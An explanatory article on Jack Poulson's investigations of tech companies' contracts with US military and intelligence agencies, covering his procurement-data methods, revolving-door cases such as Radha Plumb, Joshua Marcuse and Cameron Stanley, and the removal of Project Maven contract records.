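# Jack Poulson's reporting on the revolving door between Big Tech and US national security

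## Who is Jack Poulson, and how does he trace ties between tech companies and the security agencies?

Jack Poulson is a mathematician and former Google research scientist who investigates technology companies' business with the US military, intelligence services and police. He runs Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit he founded in 2019 that publishes reports and a searchable database of government contracts and lobbying. He also writes All-Source Intelligence, a newsletter on technology and national security. Part of his work concerns the revolving door, meaning the movement of people between government posts and companies that those posts oversee, advise or buy from. Examples include a Pentagon official who leaves for a software supplier and a tech executive who takes a Pentagon job. Changing jobs is not misconduct, and it does not by itself show whether a contract went to the wrong company.

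### From Google to Tech Inquiry

Poulson finished a doctorate in computational and applied mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2012 and then taught at Georgia Tech and Stanford, according to *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, a Disruption Institute page on his research fellowship there. He joined Google in May 2016, where his job included building recommendation systems, which suggest items similar to those a user has already picked. He later applied the same technique to defense contractors.

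Poulson left Google over Dragonfly, a censored search engine that the company was secretly building for the Chinese market. He had not worked on it, but after news of the project broke on August 1, 2018, he questioned his managers. He decided in mid-August to resign, and his last day was August 31, The Intercept (2018) reported. He believed he was one of about five employees to quit over the project. In his own essay for The Intercept (2018), Poulson wrote that he and his colleagues had searched Google's internal source code and found a blacklist of search terms that included "human rights", and code that tied searches to users' phone numbers. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told him that the company would censor only a small number of queries, but Poulson thought the share of queries didn't matter. That September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, asking it to protect future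 whistleblowers and calling Dragonfly part of "a broad pattern of unaccountable decision-making across the tech industry" (The Intercept, *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act*, 2018).

In 2018 thousands of Google employees also objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 that applies AI to drone footage and later to targeting. Google left the program. Poulson took no part in those protests, and he says in *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War* that he regrets his silence. In 2019 he was invited to a closed meeting at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Senior military and intelligence officials there questioned him on why tech workers should be free to refuse weapons work, as he recounted in a 2023 Racket News interview, *Forget Bellingcat. Meet a Real "Open Source" Watchdog*. Right after the meeting, he began filing Freedom of Information requests for contracts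 between companies and the offices that the Pentagon had set up to bring in commercial technology.

He founded Tech Inquiry that summer with four other people from the technology world, two of them fellow Google dissidents, according to IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting the dots*, which also describes his full-time post there as unpaid. Poulson is open about not being neutral, and told Racket News that he wants to expose intelligence agencies and billionaires "rather than become friends with them". By his account, two funders of a later project demanded that he delete findings about Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which pushed him toward work he could do on very little money. Research using public contracting records is possible on such a budget.

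### The Pentagon bodies in his reporting

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of technology and business figures, only advises the Pentagon. Its first chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Defense Innovation Unit buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, often from startups. Olney (2019), in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, counted both among the Pentagon's efforts to close its gap with Silicon Valley.

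The newer Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed most of an earlier body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and is central to how the Pentagon handles data. The person who runs the office is also called the CDAO. According to Air University, an Air Force school, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered each military service to send the CDAO a catalog of its data within 30 days.

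### Following the money: the 2020 report

Poulson's information requests got slow or heavily redacted replies, or none at all. So he turned to the Federal Procurement Data System, the official database of US contract awards, and spent, by his estimate, thousands of hours cleaning its data. He used the data to write *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), which covers awards that agencies signed or modified between the start of 2016 and early July 2020. The paper disputes a claim that had spread since Google dropped Maven, that Silicon Valley as a whole had turned away from the military and so endangered the country.

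Searching the database for "Microsoft" and adding up the dollars gives a wrong total, partly because one supplier may appear under many names. Poulson found a "microsoft corporation sitz in redmond corporation", for example, and wrote more than 9,000 rules to correct supplier names. When the contractor SAIC split in 2013, the spun-off company took the old name and the parent became Leidos, so an entry for "SAIC" could mean either firm, and Poulson needed more than 60 business identification numbers to tell them apart. He wrote over 650 more rules for agencies, partly because officials often enter a purchase by the Defense Intelligence Agency as one by the Department of Defense. He then added more than 5,000 links between subsidiaries and their owners, so that a total for Dell would include the companies Dell controls.

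That leaves the question of what a contract is worth, and here JEDI is the best example. JEDI was a Pentagon cloud computing contract that Microsoft won in October 2019, against protests from Amazon. The database carries three values for an award:

- the obligated amount, which the government has legally committed;
- the current amount, which adds the options it has exercised;
- the potential amount, which assumes that it exercises every option.

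In a consistent record, the obligated amount is no larger than the current amount, and the current amount is no larger than the potential amount. For JEDI, the obligated amount was $0 and the potential amount was $10 billion. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, said the winner was guaranteed a minimum of $1 million over two years, and the database lists that sum in a separate order under the contract. A journalist could therefore report the contract's value as $0, $1 million or $10 billion and cite an official source for each figure. Poulson found several more extreme cases, in which the obligated and current amounts were zero and the potential amount was almost exactly $1 trillion.

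Poulson concluded that no single measure was reliable and that rankings were safer to use than sums. He ranked each agency's suppliers by each of three measures and kept each company's best rank. At Customs and Border Protection, IBM came 2nd by obligated amount, 3rd by current amount and 19th by potential amount, so he counted it as 2nd.

Keeping the best of three ranks is a sensible way to handle bad data, but it lets a contract with no money yet committed count as much as one that has already paid out. Microsoft, for example, ranked second among direct suppliers to the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's network provider, solely because of the JEDI contract's $10 billion ceiling. Poulson calls these scores "influence rankings", but they measure a company's place in an agency's spending, which doesn't show whether anyone at the agency listened to the company.

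#### Sales through other companies

Direct awards don't include much of tech companies' government business, because these companies often sell through resellers and larger contractors. Direct awards alone would have made Microsoft look like the only significant defense contractor among the five biggest tech companies. So Poulson searched the award descriptions for company and product names, checked the matches by hand, removed the false ones, and estimated the share of each remaining award that went to the company.

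He kept 6,860 such records for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google. Palantir, the data analysis firm, had 26, and Anduril, the weapons startup, had none. Amazon's position changed most, since nearly all of its cloud sales to the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments had gone through intermediaries such as Four Points Technology and ECS Federal. Poulson calls these records subcontracts, a slightly loose term for awards made to other companies in which the description mentions Microsoft or Amazon. In a small percentage of them, the company is only mentioned by name and receives no money.

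He concluded from the finished rankings that talk of a massive divide was "anecdotal and qualitatively false". Among the well-known companies he studied, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts. Contrary to the headlines, Hewlett Packard and its offshoots, IBM, Microsoft and Dell were far bigger suppliers than Palantir or Anduril.

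This answers the broad claim well but is weaker against a narrower one. Of the 6,860 Microsoft records, 6,417 had nothing to do with cloud computing, and "windows licenses" was one of the search terms. A company can sell the Army office software and still refuse to build targeting systems. Google did roughly that, and Poulson describes it as supporting the Pentagon's cloud and cybersecurity without working directly on weapons. Hewlett Packard's result comes almost entirely from Perspecta, a spin-off that combined the government business of older IT contractors, so its rank is a poor guide to opinion in Palo Alto.

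The project's second product used methods from recommendation systems to find which companies "contract like Palantir". Poulson built a large table, A, that scores how often suppliers, agencies and the words in contract descriptions occur together, and approximated it as the product of two much thinner tables, A ≈ XYᵀ. Each supplier becomes a row of 150 numbers in X, and suppliers whose rows point in similar directions have similar contracts. For Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, the five nearest matches among more than 130,000 companies were its parent company and four other forensics firms. Poulson uses the lists to find obscure companies worth a closer look, but draws no conclusions from a match.

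### What "Easy as PAI" added

The 2020 method could find a hidden supplier only if an official had typed its name, or its product's name, into the description of the main award. To look for the others, Poulson added subaward data in *Easy as PAI* (short for "publicly available information") in September 2021. The data came from USASpending.gov, a government site that lists the contractors on a main award and the firms they pay. He also extended the database to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. By 2023 it covered more than 30 countries.

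The full text of *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* includes a small example of the difference. US Special Operations Command had committed about $1.6 million to a subsidiary of BAE Systems, the British arms company, for autonomous surveillance. BAE then paid $235,000 to smileML, a startup that sells emotion recognition software. No main award linked smileML to the command, so the earlier search could not have found it. Poulson also used the data to map companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, working under ECS Federal's three main contracts for Project Maven.

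Even so, the subaward lists are incomplete. The Pentagon had confirmed that Google worked on Maven under ECS Federal, but Google does not appear in the public subawards. The CIA kept a multibillion-dollar cloud deal with five companies out of the procurement records, and a $10 billion award from the National Security Agency to Amazon became public only because Microsoft protested it. Poulson therefore treats press investigations as a necessary supplement to the data. These gaps also make a company's absence from his database weak evidence that it has no contract.

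### Following people

Procurement records name companies but rarely the relevant executives, so Poulson needs other sources to trace careers. In 2020 he added a list of Pentagon revolving-door cases kept by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, to Tech Inquiry's database, but he left its entries out of the report itself. Since then he has been adding ambassadors and their business and nonprofit ties, the reported terms of CIA station chiefs, and the management history of the intelligence agencies.

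The newsletter, which he started in the spring of 2023, follows individuals more closely. He draws on official biographies, company announcements, press reports, leaks, whistleblowers and hundreds of information requests a year. He also goes to surveillance industry conferences, discreetly if he has to, and after one Navy special operations event he published a list of 188 industry attendees. In his author note, which Reletter's *All-Source Intelligence* reproduces, he asks readers to send tips over the encrypted app Signal.

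These sources are not equally good, so it matters which one supports a claim. In March 2024, Poulson reported in *Pentagon's new AI chief is former Google Trust & Safety exec* that Radha Plumb would take over the CDAO. Readers could check her earlier jobs at Google and Facebook against the Department of Defense biography. They can't check an anonymous tip this way unless Poulson also publishes a document.

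Career histories and contract records cannot show that a hire influenced a contract. Poulson's 2020 report notes that Google Cloud hired the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, and that the Defense Innovation Unit gave Google Cloud a contract roughly two weeks later. Showing that the hire helped bring about the contract would require other evidence, such as bid evaluations, emails or a witness.

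Poulson's evidence on money is also broader than his evidence on careers. His rankings of the money cover dozens of companies and 26 agencies, but the 2020 report has no matching count of people who moved, and his evidence on careers consists of individual cases. These cases can show that particular officials went to particular companies, but not what share of departing officials did so or whether that share has grown, because that would require also counting the officials who went elsewhere.

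## Which people and firms has he documented?

Some of the people Poulson writes about moved from technology companies to the Pentagon, others moved in the opposite direction, and several have moved more than once. Radha Iyengar Plumb, for example, went from government to industry and back, and has since left government again.

### From industry into government

Plumb is an economist who worked on national security before she worked in Silicon Valley. In his March 2024 post, Poulson wrote that she became chief of staff to the assistant secretary of defense for special operations in May 2012. She then spent about a year each at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, and about two years as a senior economist at the think tank RAND. After that she took a policy job at Facebook. From February 2020 she spent roughly a year at Google as director of research and insights for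 Trust & Safety, the team that deals with abuse of the company's products.

Her Department of Defense biography lists the same posts and the ones that followed. She returned to the Pentagon as chief of staff to the deputy secretary, rose to second in command of the acquisition and sustainment office, and became head of the CDAO on April 9, 2024. An anonymous source told Poulson about the appointment the day before he published, and the trade outlet Breaking Defense reported it the day he published, which confirmed the tip.

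Poulson correctly calls her a former Google executive in his headline, but she had left Google about three years earlier and had held two senior Pentagon jobs since. For anyone interested in contracts, her time in the acquisition office is more relevant than her year at Google, because that office oversees how the Pentagon buys things. Neither Poulson nor the biography describes a decision of hers that favored Google or Facebook. Poulson argues that her special operations post and her Google job overlap in information warfare against China and Russia, but he gives no example of such work by her at Google.

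Other reporters covered Plumb's next move. DefenseScoop's *Former Pentagon CDAO Radha Plumb takes AI transformation role at IBM* reports that she left the CDAO in January 2025 and started at IBM as a vice president on July 14. Her job is to try out AI tools inside IBM before the company sells them to clients. She also saw an opportunity for IBM to work with the Pentagon on supply chains, logistics and contracting. IBM was already one of the bigger military technology suppliers in Poulson's 2020 rankings, so this is a clear case of the revolving door. But the duties she described are mostly internal, and DefenseScoop mentions no contract resulting from the move.

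Plumb's predecessor at the CDAO, Craig Martell, had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Poulson mentions him only briefly and reports no business between Lyft and the office. Andrew Moore fits Poulson's theme more closely, because he had run AI at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses and government agencies. In April 2023 he became an AI adviser to US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. The command's chief technology officer said Moore's work would help three task forces that bring AI to the battlefield, one each from the Army, Navy and Air Force.

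Poulson noticed, however, that Moore had since mostly presented himself as chief executive of Lovelace AI, a Pittsburgh startup. An adviser who also runs an AI company could profit from what he learns. Poulson doesn't report what Moore advised on or what Lovelace AI sold to the military, and whether Moore profited would depend on both.

Cameron Stanley is the most striking recent case, though the reporting on him is not Poulson's. After Plumb left, Douglas Matty ran the CDAO from April to December 2025, and Andrew Mapes then became acting head, DefenseScoop reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Stanley as the permanent successor on January 12, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon names Cameron Stanley next AI chief*. According to the CDAO's *Leadership* page, Stanley ran Project Maven from 2021 to 2022, held a senior data post for Pentagon intelligence until 2024, and then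 worked at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. *Cameron Stanley*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, dates the Amazon job from April 2024 to January 2026. At Amazon, he helped US intelligence agencies move to the company's cloud.

Amazon was among the Maven subcontractors Poulson had mapped in 2021. Stanley therefore went from running Maven to working for one of its suppliers, then came back to lead the office that now runs Maven's main software. These moves don't establish whether he made any decision in Amazon's favor.

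Stanley still leads the office. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office redesigned its website at the same time. The old leadership page gave the work histories of nine officials. Two of them, Davey Gibian and Rob Malpass, had worked at Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and intelligence.

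*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new site lists only Stanley and his deputy, Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program. That leaves readers with fewer official biographies to compare with Poulson's accounts.

### From government into industry

Joshua Marcuse was executive director of the Defense Innovation Board while Eric Schmidt chaired it. After Google employees protested against Maven and the company published principles for its own use of AI, the board drafted AI principles for the military, and Marcuse played a central part. He told Defense One in January 2019 that the Pentagon could address many of its current and potential partners' concerns through caution and rigorous testing. Google Cloud hired him directly from the board in May 2020, about two weeks before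 it won a Defense Innovation Unit contract for a secure cloud management system. Poulson documented this sequence in his July 2020 contracting report, with most of the detail in the notes.

Poulson wrote that Google "poached" Marcuse "and then landed" the contract, which leaves readers to connect the two. The hire seems unlikely to have won Google the award. Federal agencies usually take much longer than two weeks to choose a supplier, so the unit had probably done most of its evaluation before Marcuse changed jobs. Marcuse's board was also separate from the unit that made the award.

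It would be more serious if Marcuse had helped Google while he was still at the Pentagon and already discussing a job with the company. Poulson presents no evidence of that. Checking would require knowing when the job talks began, whether Marcuse stepped aside from matters involving Google, and whether he dealt with the unit's buyers. The sequence better supports the main argument of the 2020 report. Critics had called Google's withdrawal from weapons work treasonous, yet the company was hiring from the Pentagon's innovation offices and winning their business.

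Poulson went further in the notes and called such moves "a bona fide trend" among people around Google and Schmidt, though his two examples are not enough to establish one. The second was Chris Lynch, who led the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, and criticized Google employees for refusing to build weapons. Lynch then became chief executive of a weapons software company with Schmidt on its board. Poulson credits a ProPublica investigation for this information. Lynch's move is more clearly connected to his public role than Marcuse's, because he entered a business he had promoted in office.

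By 2024 Poulson could point to more senior names at Google. Google Public Sector, the company's arm for government customers, had three former top officials on its board:

- Tony Thomas, who had commanded US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for elite units across the military;
- David Goldfein, a former Air Force chief of staff;
- Dawn Meyerriecks, who had headed the CIA's science and technology directorate.

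Poulson understood this arm to handle Google's part in two multibillion-dollar cloud deals, one with the CIA and one with the Pentagon, so the directors had come from the institutions that were buying. He added the paragraph on the board after publishing his post on Plumb. He doesn't say when the three joined, so it is unclear whether they arrived in time to help win those deals.

### Eric Schmidt's advisory posts

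Schmidt appears in several of these stories, but he took up official advisory work after running Google, rather than leaving a government job for a supplier. Poulson noted in 2020 that Schmidt had chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, from the start. Schmidt went on to lead the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Poulson describes as "a privatized continuation" of the commission.

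Neither official body could award a contract, so Schmidt's influence came through advice. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, called the commission's final report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission". Schmidt also sat on the board of Lynch's company, which gave him a stake in how the Pentagon took that kind of advice. An adviser in his position can raise demand for what such companies sell without speaking to a contracting officer.

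Government advisory boards deliberately recruit from industry because they want people who know the technology, and those people tend to have investments in it. The private project poses a different problem because it can continue the commission's work and draw on its reputation without answering to Congress as the commission did.

### Ryan Paterson and IST Research

Methods from a government program ended up in the official Ryan Paterson's own company. Poulson (2023) reconstructed the case in *Mai Tais, More Eyes, and Mercenaries* from unpublished program reports, a company flyer, procurement records and a contract he obtained through a Freedom of Information request.

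Paterson, a former Marine and applied mathematician, spent nearly three years as a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. After a short time at BAE Systems, he founded IST Research in March 2008. The company was barely surviving when he went back to DARPA in January 2010 as deputy head of one of its offices. Poulson is most interested in this second DARPA job, after which Paterson returned to IST Research.

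At DARPA he worked on More Eyes, an effort to gather information from Afghan civilians by text message, radio and other means. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had asked DARPA for better ways to collect it. In the most successful pilot, which used a local nonprofit radio station, the team collected more than 12,000 text messages. Other parts of the program were closer to spying, such as asking Afghans to "passively observe and report" to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

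In a 2011 report on More Eyes, Paterson recommended that DARPA hand the program over to "an organization that can logically employ its capabilities". He left DARPA two months later. By September 2012, IST had a flyer explaining how it had expanded on the program's techniques and why USAID and DARPA programs needed them. Todd Huffman, who had worked on More Eyes with Paterson, became IST's chief crowdsourcing architect.

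IST later won larger contracts. It received about $7.8 million between September 2014 and the end of 2017 from DARPA's Memex project, which built search tools for investigating human trafficking and the Islamic State. In 2018 the Army agreed to pay $48.3 million over five years for Pulse, IST's platform for sending messages to people in conflict zones and collecting their replies.

A special operations contract followed in June 2020. IST advertised it as worth $66 million and said it would give a voice to marginalized populations. Poulson found in procurement records that the contract had a ceiling of roughly $316 million and that agencies had committed $55.4 million of it by May 2023. The contract he obtained included a "Tactical Information Warfare Kit" and a year of location data from mobile phones. Schmidt's commission had cited the contract in its final report as an example of work against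 disinformation, using IST's press release as its source.

Poulson published the underlying documents, so readers can trace the technique from the government program to the company's sales material. The documents are weaker evidence of a corrupt handover, because Paterson did not name a company in his recommendation and DARPA's Memex money arrived almost three years after he left. The most important questions are what stake he kept in IST while he was at DARPA and whether the agency's ethics officials approved it. IST did receive a small part of a $30 billion FBI technology contract in that period, through a partner company, but the contract was not DARPA's. Paterson did not respond to Poulson's request for comment.

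Others from the same DARPA circle moved to larger companies. Chris White, who ran Memex, became a general manager at Microsoft in 2015, and his colleague Dan Kaufman went to Google that year. Poulson disclosed that he had worked on another of White's DARPA programs as a young professor.

Poulson also named two Biden administration officials with ties to IST, one much weaker than the other. Neilesh Shelat was a director at IST for most of 2020 before becoming deputy director of a USAID bureau. Mark Latonero, who joined the White House's AI office in February 2023, had led a team at the think tank Data & Society, which worked on Memex as an IST subcontractor. Data & Society told Poulson that the subcontract ended in September 2015.

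### Former officials at Scale AI, Primer and Accrete

*"Your AI is Your Rifle"*, which Poulson published in April 2024, covers companies that sell AI to the military. While searching Google for something else, he had found slides, agendas and photographs that Alethia Labs, a contractor that ran AI courses for the CDAO, had left on its website. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the material came mainly from one of its training courses.

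The slides are good evidence of what companies were trying to sell. Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems, told special operations staff that such data was "ammo" for "AI wars". Primer showed how its text-analysis software could write targeting reports from human sources, public information and intercepted signals. Microsoft pitched OpenAI's tools to the military in October 2023, about three months before OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI told Poulson it had no part in the presentation.

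Poulson's information on careers came largely from elsewhere, including press releases, company websites and older news stories. He named these former officials:

| Person | Earlier government post | Role at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Makridis | CIA chief operating officer | Adviser to Scale AI |
| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer under Trump | Managing director at Scale AI |
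| Heather Horniak | CIA representative | Spokesperson for Scale AI |
| Tony Thomas | Head of Special Operations Command | Member of Primer's federal advisory board |
| Dawn Meyerriecks | Head of the CIA's science and technology directorate | Member of Primer's federal advisory board |
| Clayton Hutmacher | Director of operations, Special Operations Command | Adviser to Primer |
| Stanley McChrystal | Head of Joint Special Operations Command | Adviser to Accrete |
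| Bill Wall | Commander of a computer operations unit under McChrystal's command | Head of federal sales at Accrete |

Brett McGurk earned $100,000 from Primer after less than a year on its board of directors and then coordinated Middle East policy at the National Security Council. Poulson credits The American Prospect with that finding.

An advisory seat can mean regular work or little more than a name on a website, and a list of titles doesn't show which. Wall's job is easier to interpret because Accrete, whose software maps links between companies and people, employed him to sell to the government. Its customers included the special operations forces in which he had served.

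The leak showed that Primer still listed Meyerriecks in slides for Special Operations Command staff in March 2024, although it had taken her name off its public website in late 2023. Thomas had once led that command, so his name might also have helped Primer with this audience. But Poulson writes only that Primer's board "has included" him, so it is unclear whether he was still an adviser when the company made its pitch.

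## Why does he think these networks weaken accountability?

Poulson's argument, pieced together from his 2020 report, newsletter and interviews, is roughly as follows. Companies that sell to the security agencies answer to only a few groups: officials who might criticize or regulate them, their own employees, and outsiders who read the contract records. Officials who have a stake in these companies, or can expect one later, have a reason to go easy on them. Executives and officials tell employees that military work is a patriotic duty. The contract records leave out much of what outsiders would need. Poulson has evidence for parts of this, but he mostly implies that people changing jobs connects these parts, and the argument is weakest there.

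### Who gets criticized over China

In the 2020 report, Poulson accuses US security officials of openly criticizing companies for giving in to authoritarian governments only when those companies do little work for the Pentagon. Google drew this kind of criticism after it dropped Maven while pursuing business in China. Poulson contrasts that with the treatment of bigger suppliers. Microsoft had complied with Chinese censorship demands since it launched its search engine Bing there in 2009. Cisco sold China routers for the "Great Firewall", the country's internet censorship system, and allegedly designed a module to target a dissident religious group. Yet executives who work with the Pentagon, such as Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, "are welcomed as leaders". In his essay for tech workers, Poulson called China a "cudgel" that the defense industry uses against companies that dare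 to debate building its weapons.

If he is right, a company can shield itself from public criticism by selling to the Pentagon. Poulson doesn't put it that way, but this protection would make the double standard a problem of accountability as well as hypocrisy.

The report's notes cite two generals as examples. Joseph Dunford criticized Google while he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. After retiring, he joined the board of the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin. H.R. McMaster, who helped design US strategy on China, joined the board of the video call company Zoom. Zoom then publicly defended blocking an online event commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Poulson considers McMaster's case the more glaring contradiction.

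The charge doesn't fit Dunford well, because Poulson doesn't accuse Lockheed of helping an authoritarian government. Dunford pressed tech companies to work with the military and later joined a company that depends on military spending, but that doesn't show he had such a job in mind when he criticized Google. The charge fits McMaster better, because he criticized China and later joined Zoom, which had gone along with Chinese censorship. Still, Poulson doesn't report what McMaster thought of Zoom's decision or whether the board had any part in it.

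The pattern also has a less cynical explanation. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, whom Poulson quotes, objected to Google pursuing business in China while staying away from the US military. Someone who cares mainly about the military balance could consistently find that worse than censorship alone. For that person, human rights would be a secondary argument, which is close to what Poulson suspects, but no financial motive would be needed. Poulson's word "only" is also too strong for his evidence. He gives telling examples, but he didn't compare officials' statements about many companies with each company's Pentagon sales.

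### John Ashcroft and Oracle

The report's plainest example of private gain from public office is John Ashcroft, attorney general under George W. Bush. Poulson wrote that Ashcroft left office in 2005 to form a lobbying firm, which accepted $220,000 from Oracle to help reverse an antitrust hold that Ashcroft himself had put on an acquisition.

The payment is well supported. The Register's *Oracle helps Ashcroft board the terror gravy train* (2006) reported that Ashcroft had founded the firm with David Ayres, his former chief of staff, and that Oracle had provided $220,000 of the firm's first $269,000. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Oracle Corporation* lists both men as Oracle lobbyists, gives the issue as "Anti-trust", and includes the Justice Department among the agencies they lobbied.

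The part about the hold is wrong, and Poulson seems to have merged two acquisitions. While Ashcroft was attorney general, the government sued to stop Oracle from buying PeopleSoft (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Filing Lawsuit to Block Oracle’s Proposed Acquisition of PeopleSoft*, 2004). It lost in September 2004 (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Statement Regarding District Court’s Decision in U.S. v. Oracle*, 2004), and Ashcroft's firm didn't exist until the following summer. The deal that needed approval in late 2005 was Oracle's $5.85 billion purchase of Siebel Systems. The department began its extended review in September 2005, after Ashcroft had left.

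Even after the correction, the story is uncomfortable, because a former attorney general was earning money from Oracle for antitrust work while his old department was reviewing the company's Siebel deal. Oracle's payment covered work from October 18 to December 31, 2005, according to SourceWatch's *Ashcroft Group*, a wiki page that cites a trade publication. Oracle announced that the department had closed the review on November 15, four weeks after that work began, according to eWeek's *Department of Justice Ends Probe into Oracle-Siebel Deal* (2005).

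But the department may well have approved the deal anyway. When the review opened, InformationWeek's *DOJ Probing Oracle Again, This Time Over Siebel* described a long delay as unlikely. The Los Angeles Times' *Oracle Can Pursue Hostile Bid for PeopleSoft, Judge Decides* reported that the judge in the PeopleSoft case had just rejected the government's definition of the market. That ruling gave the department's lawyers a reason to avoid a second fight. Ashcroft's time in office also doesn't fit the idea that officials go easy on future clients, because his department took Oracle to court.

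### Who should decide about military work?

Employees can sometimes restrain their company, as Google's did over Maven. Poulson thinks executives and officials spread the talk of "treason" and a "divide" to suppress workers' right to question their assignments. He adds that workers often can't tell what their work is for. He writes that when he was an academic, the Department of Energy described all its work as "stockpile stewardship" rather than weapons development.

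The Maven protest supports his point about information. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google told its staff the contract was "only" a $9 million project, but leaks showed that executives saw the potential for $250 million. Employees who believed the $9 million figure would have had less reason to object.

Several executives and officials have made the opposing case. Michael Brown, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said in July 2019 that the place to express concern about weapons was "at the ballot box". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his employees "expect a voice, but not to decide". Ellison and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, have said similar things. Their best argument is that military policy affects everyone in the country, so politicians whom voters can remove should set it. If unelected engineers at a few large companies could block a weapon, they would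 have a veto over a decision that belongs to the public.

Poulson replies that the companies don't limit their influence to elections. Palantir spends millions of dollars a year on lobbying, and Smith's idea of "corporate citizenship" allows for it. So companies push for the policies they want between elections while telling their employees to wait for the next one. This is a good answer to Karp in particular, but it doesn't settle who should decide, because corporate lobbying may be as hard to justify as an employee veto.

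Google employees' refusal to work on Maven didn't amount to deciding policy, because the government still got its system. After Google left, Palantir took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware. That weakens the worry that employees can veto government policy, but it also means that a protest at one company is a weak check on the Pentagon.

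Google's employees seem to have less say now. In 2026, more than 600 of them urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a classified Pentagon deal, but Google signed it. Google still turns down some military work on ethical grounds, as when it left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarm technology after an internal ethics review. The company officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware notes that Bloomberg saw internal records of the review.

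The revolving door plays a small part in this dispute. Poulson's best example of someone who stood to gain from the argument is Chris Lynch, who criticized Google's employees while in government and then ran a weapons software company. But Smith, Ellison and Karp had reason enough to make the same argument without having held government jobs, because the companies they ran had military customers.

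### Missing and restricted contract records

Outsiders need to know what an agency bought to judge whether a former official's employer got special treatment. On October 26, 2024, Poulson reported that the government had silently erased the public record of a $142 million Maven contract. The contract, codenamed Pavement, paid ECS Federal for drone and satellite surveillance work that Poulson says involved Microsoft and Amazon. The record of a related $52.25 million contract, for combining open-source and commercial data on an Army network, had disappeared too. He had described both contracts in 2021 in *Easy as PAI*.

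Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defense official took ten days to respond, then justified removing the records by citing two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for most federal purchasing. The first, 4.606(c), lists contracts that agencies don't report to the public database. In the GPO (2014) edition, these include contracts whose data would be classified and those that "pursuant to other authority, will not be entered", for example because reporting them would compromise national security. The second, 4.606(d), covers agencies that don't have to follow the regulation, such as the CIA. The Pentagon wouldn't tell Poulson which exempt agency it meant, or whether the national security clauses applied.

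That explanation is incomplete. The national security clause depends on another authority, which the official didn't name, and its wording fits contracts that agencies never published better than ones that had been public for three years. By contrast, an earlier Pentagon waiver let intelligence agencies withhold unclassified contract data for fiscal 2007 and 2008 but didn't apply to older records, according to FAS's *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*. One of those agencies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over Maven's targeting work in January 2023. The transfer might explain why the records disappeared, but the Pentagon hasn't said so.

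Security is a real argument for some secrecy, because contract data can reveal who is supplying a military operation while it is under way. *PGI 204.6*, the Pentagon's guidance on contract reporting, already delays publication by 90 days for this reason. The argument is weaker for Pavement, because Tech Inquiry had published the contract's details in 2021 and still keeps copies of the deleted records. The Pentagon's inspector general also named Pavement publicly about four months after Tech Inquiry did.

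The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) also shows that Maven had internal oversight. It examined Pavement, three other contracts and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Officials had monitored all five in line with the rules, and had met the contractors and checked their financial reports every week. But they hadn't written their methods down, and the inspector general warned that this made lapses more likely "as the program grows and as personnel change". The Maven team then supplied written procedures, which satisfied the inspector general.

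That warning is about losing know-how when staff leave, whether or not they go to a supplier, so it doesn't directly support Poulson's argument. The evaluation looked at how officials supervised the work, not whether any of them had a conflict of interest. The public also sees only part of this oversight, because the published version has redactions and an earlier evaluation of Maven, from November 2019, is classified.

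#### Access to AI contracts

The Pentagon buys much of its AI through Other Transaction Agreements, flexible contracts that fall outside the usual purchasing rules. USASpending.gov leaves them out, so anyone looking for them had to use the older Federal Procurement Data System. On January 27, 2025, the details stopped loading for people without a government login account. In *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*, Poulson (2025) reported that two help desk workers called the change intentional and attributed it to new software. To get an account, users had to give a name and address and accept that the site's security team could monitor them. Anonymous access returned the next morning. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the database, had not explained the interruption when Poulson updated his article.

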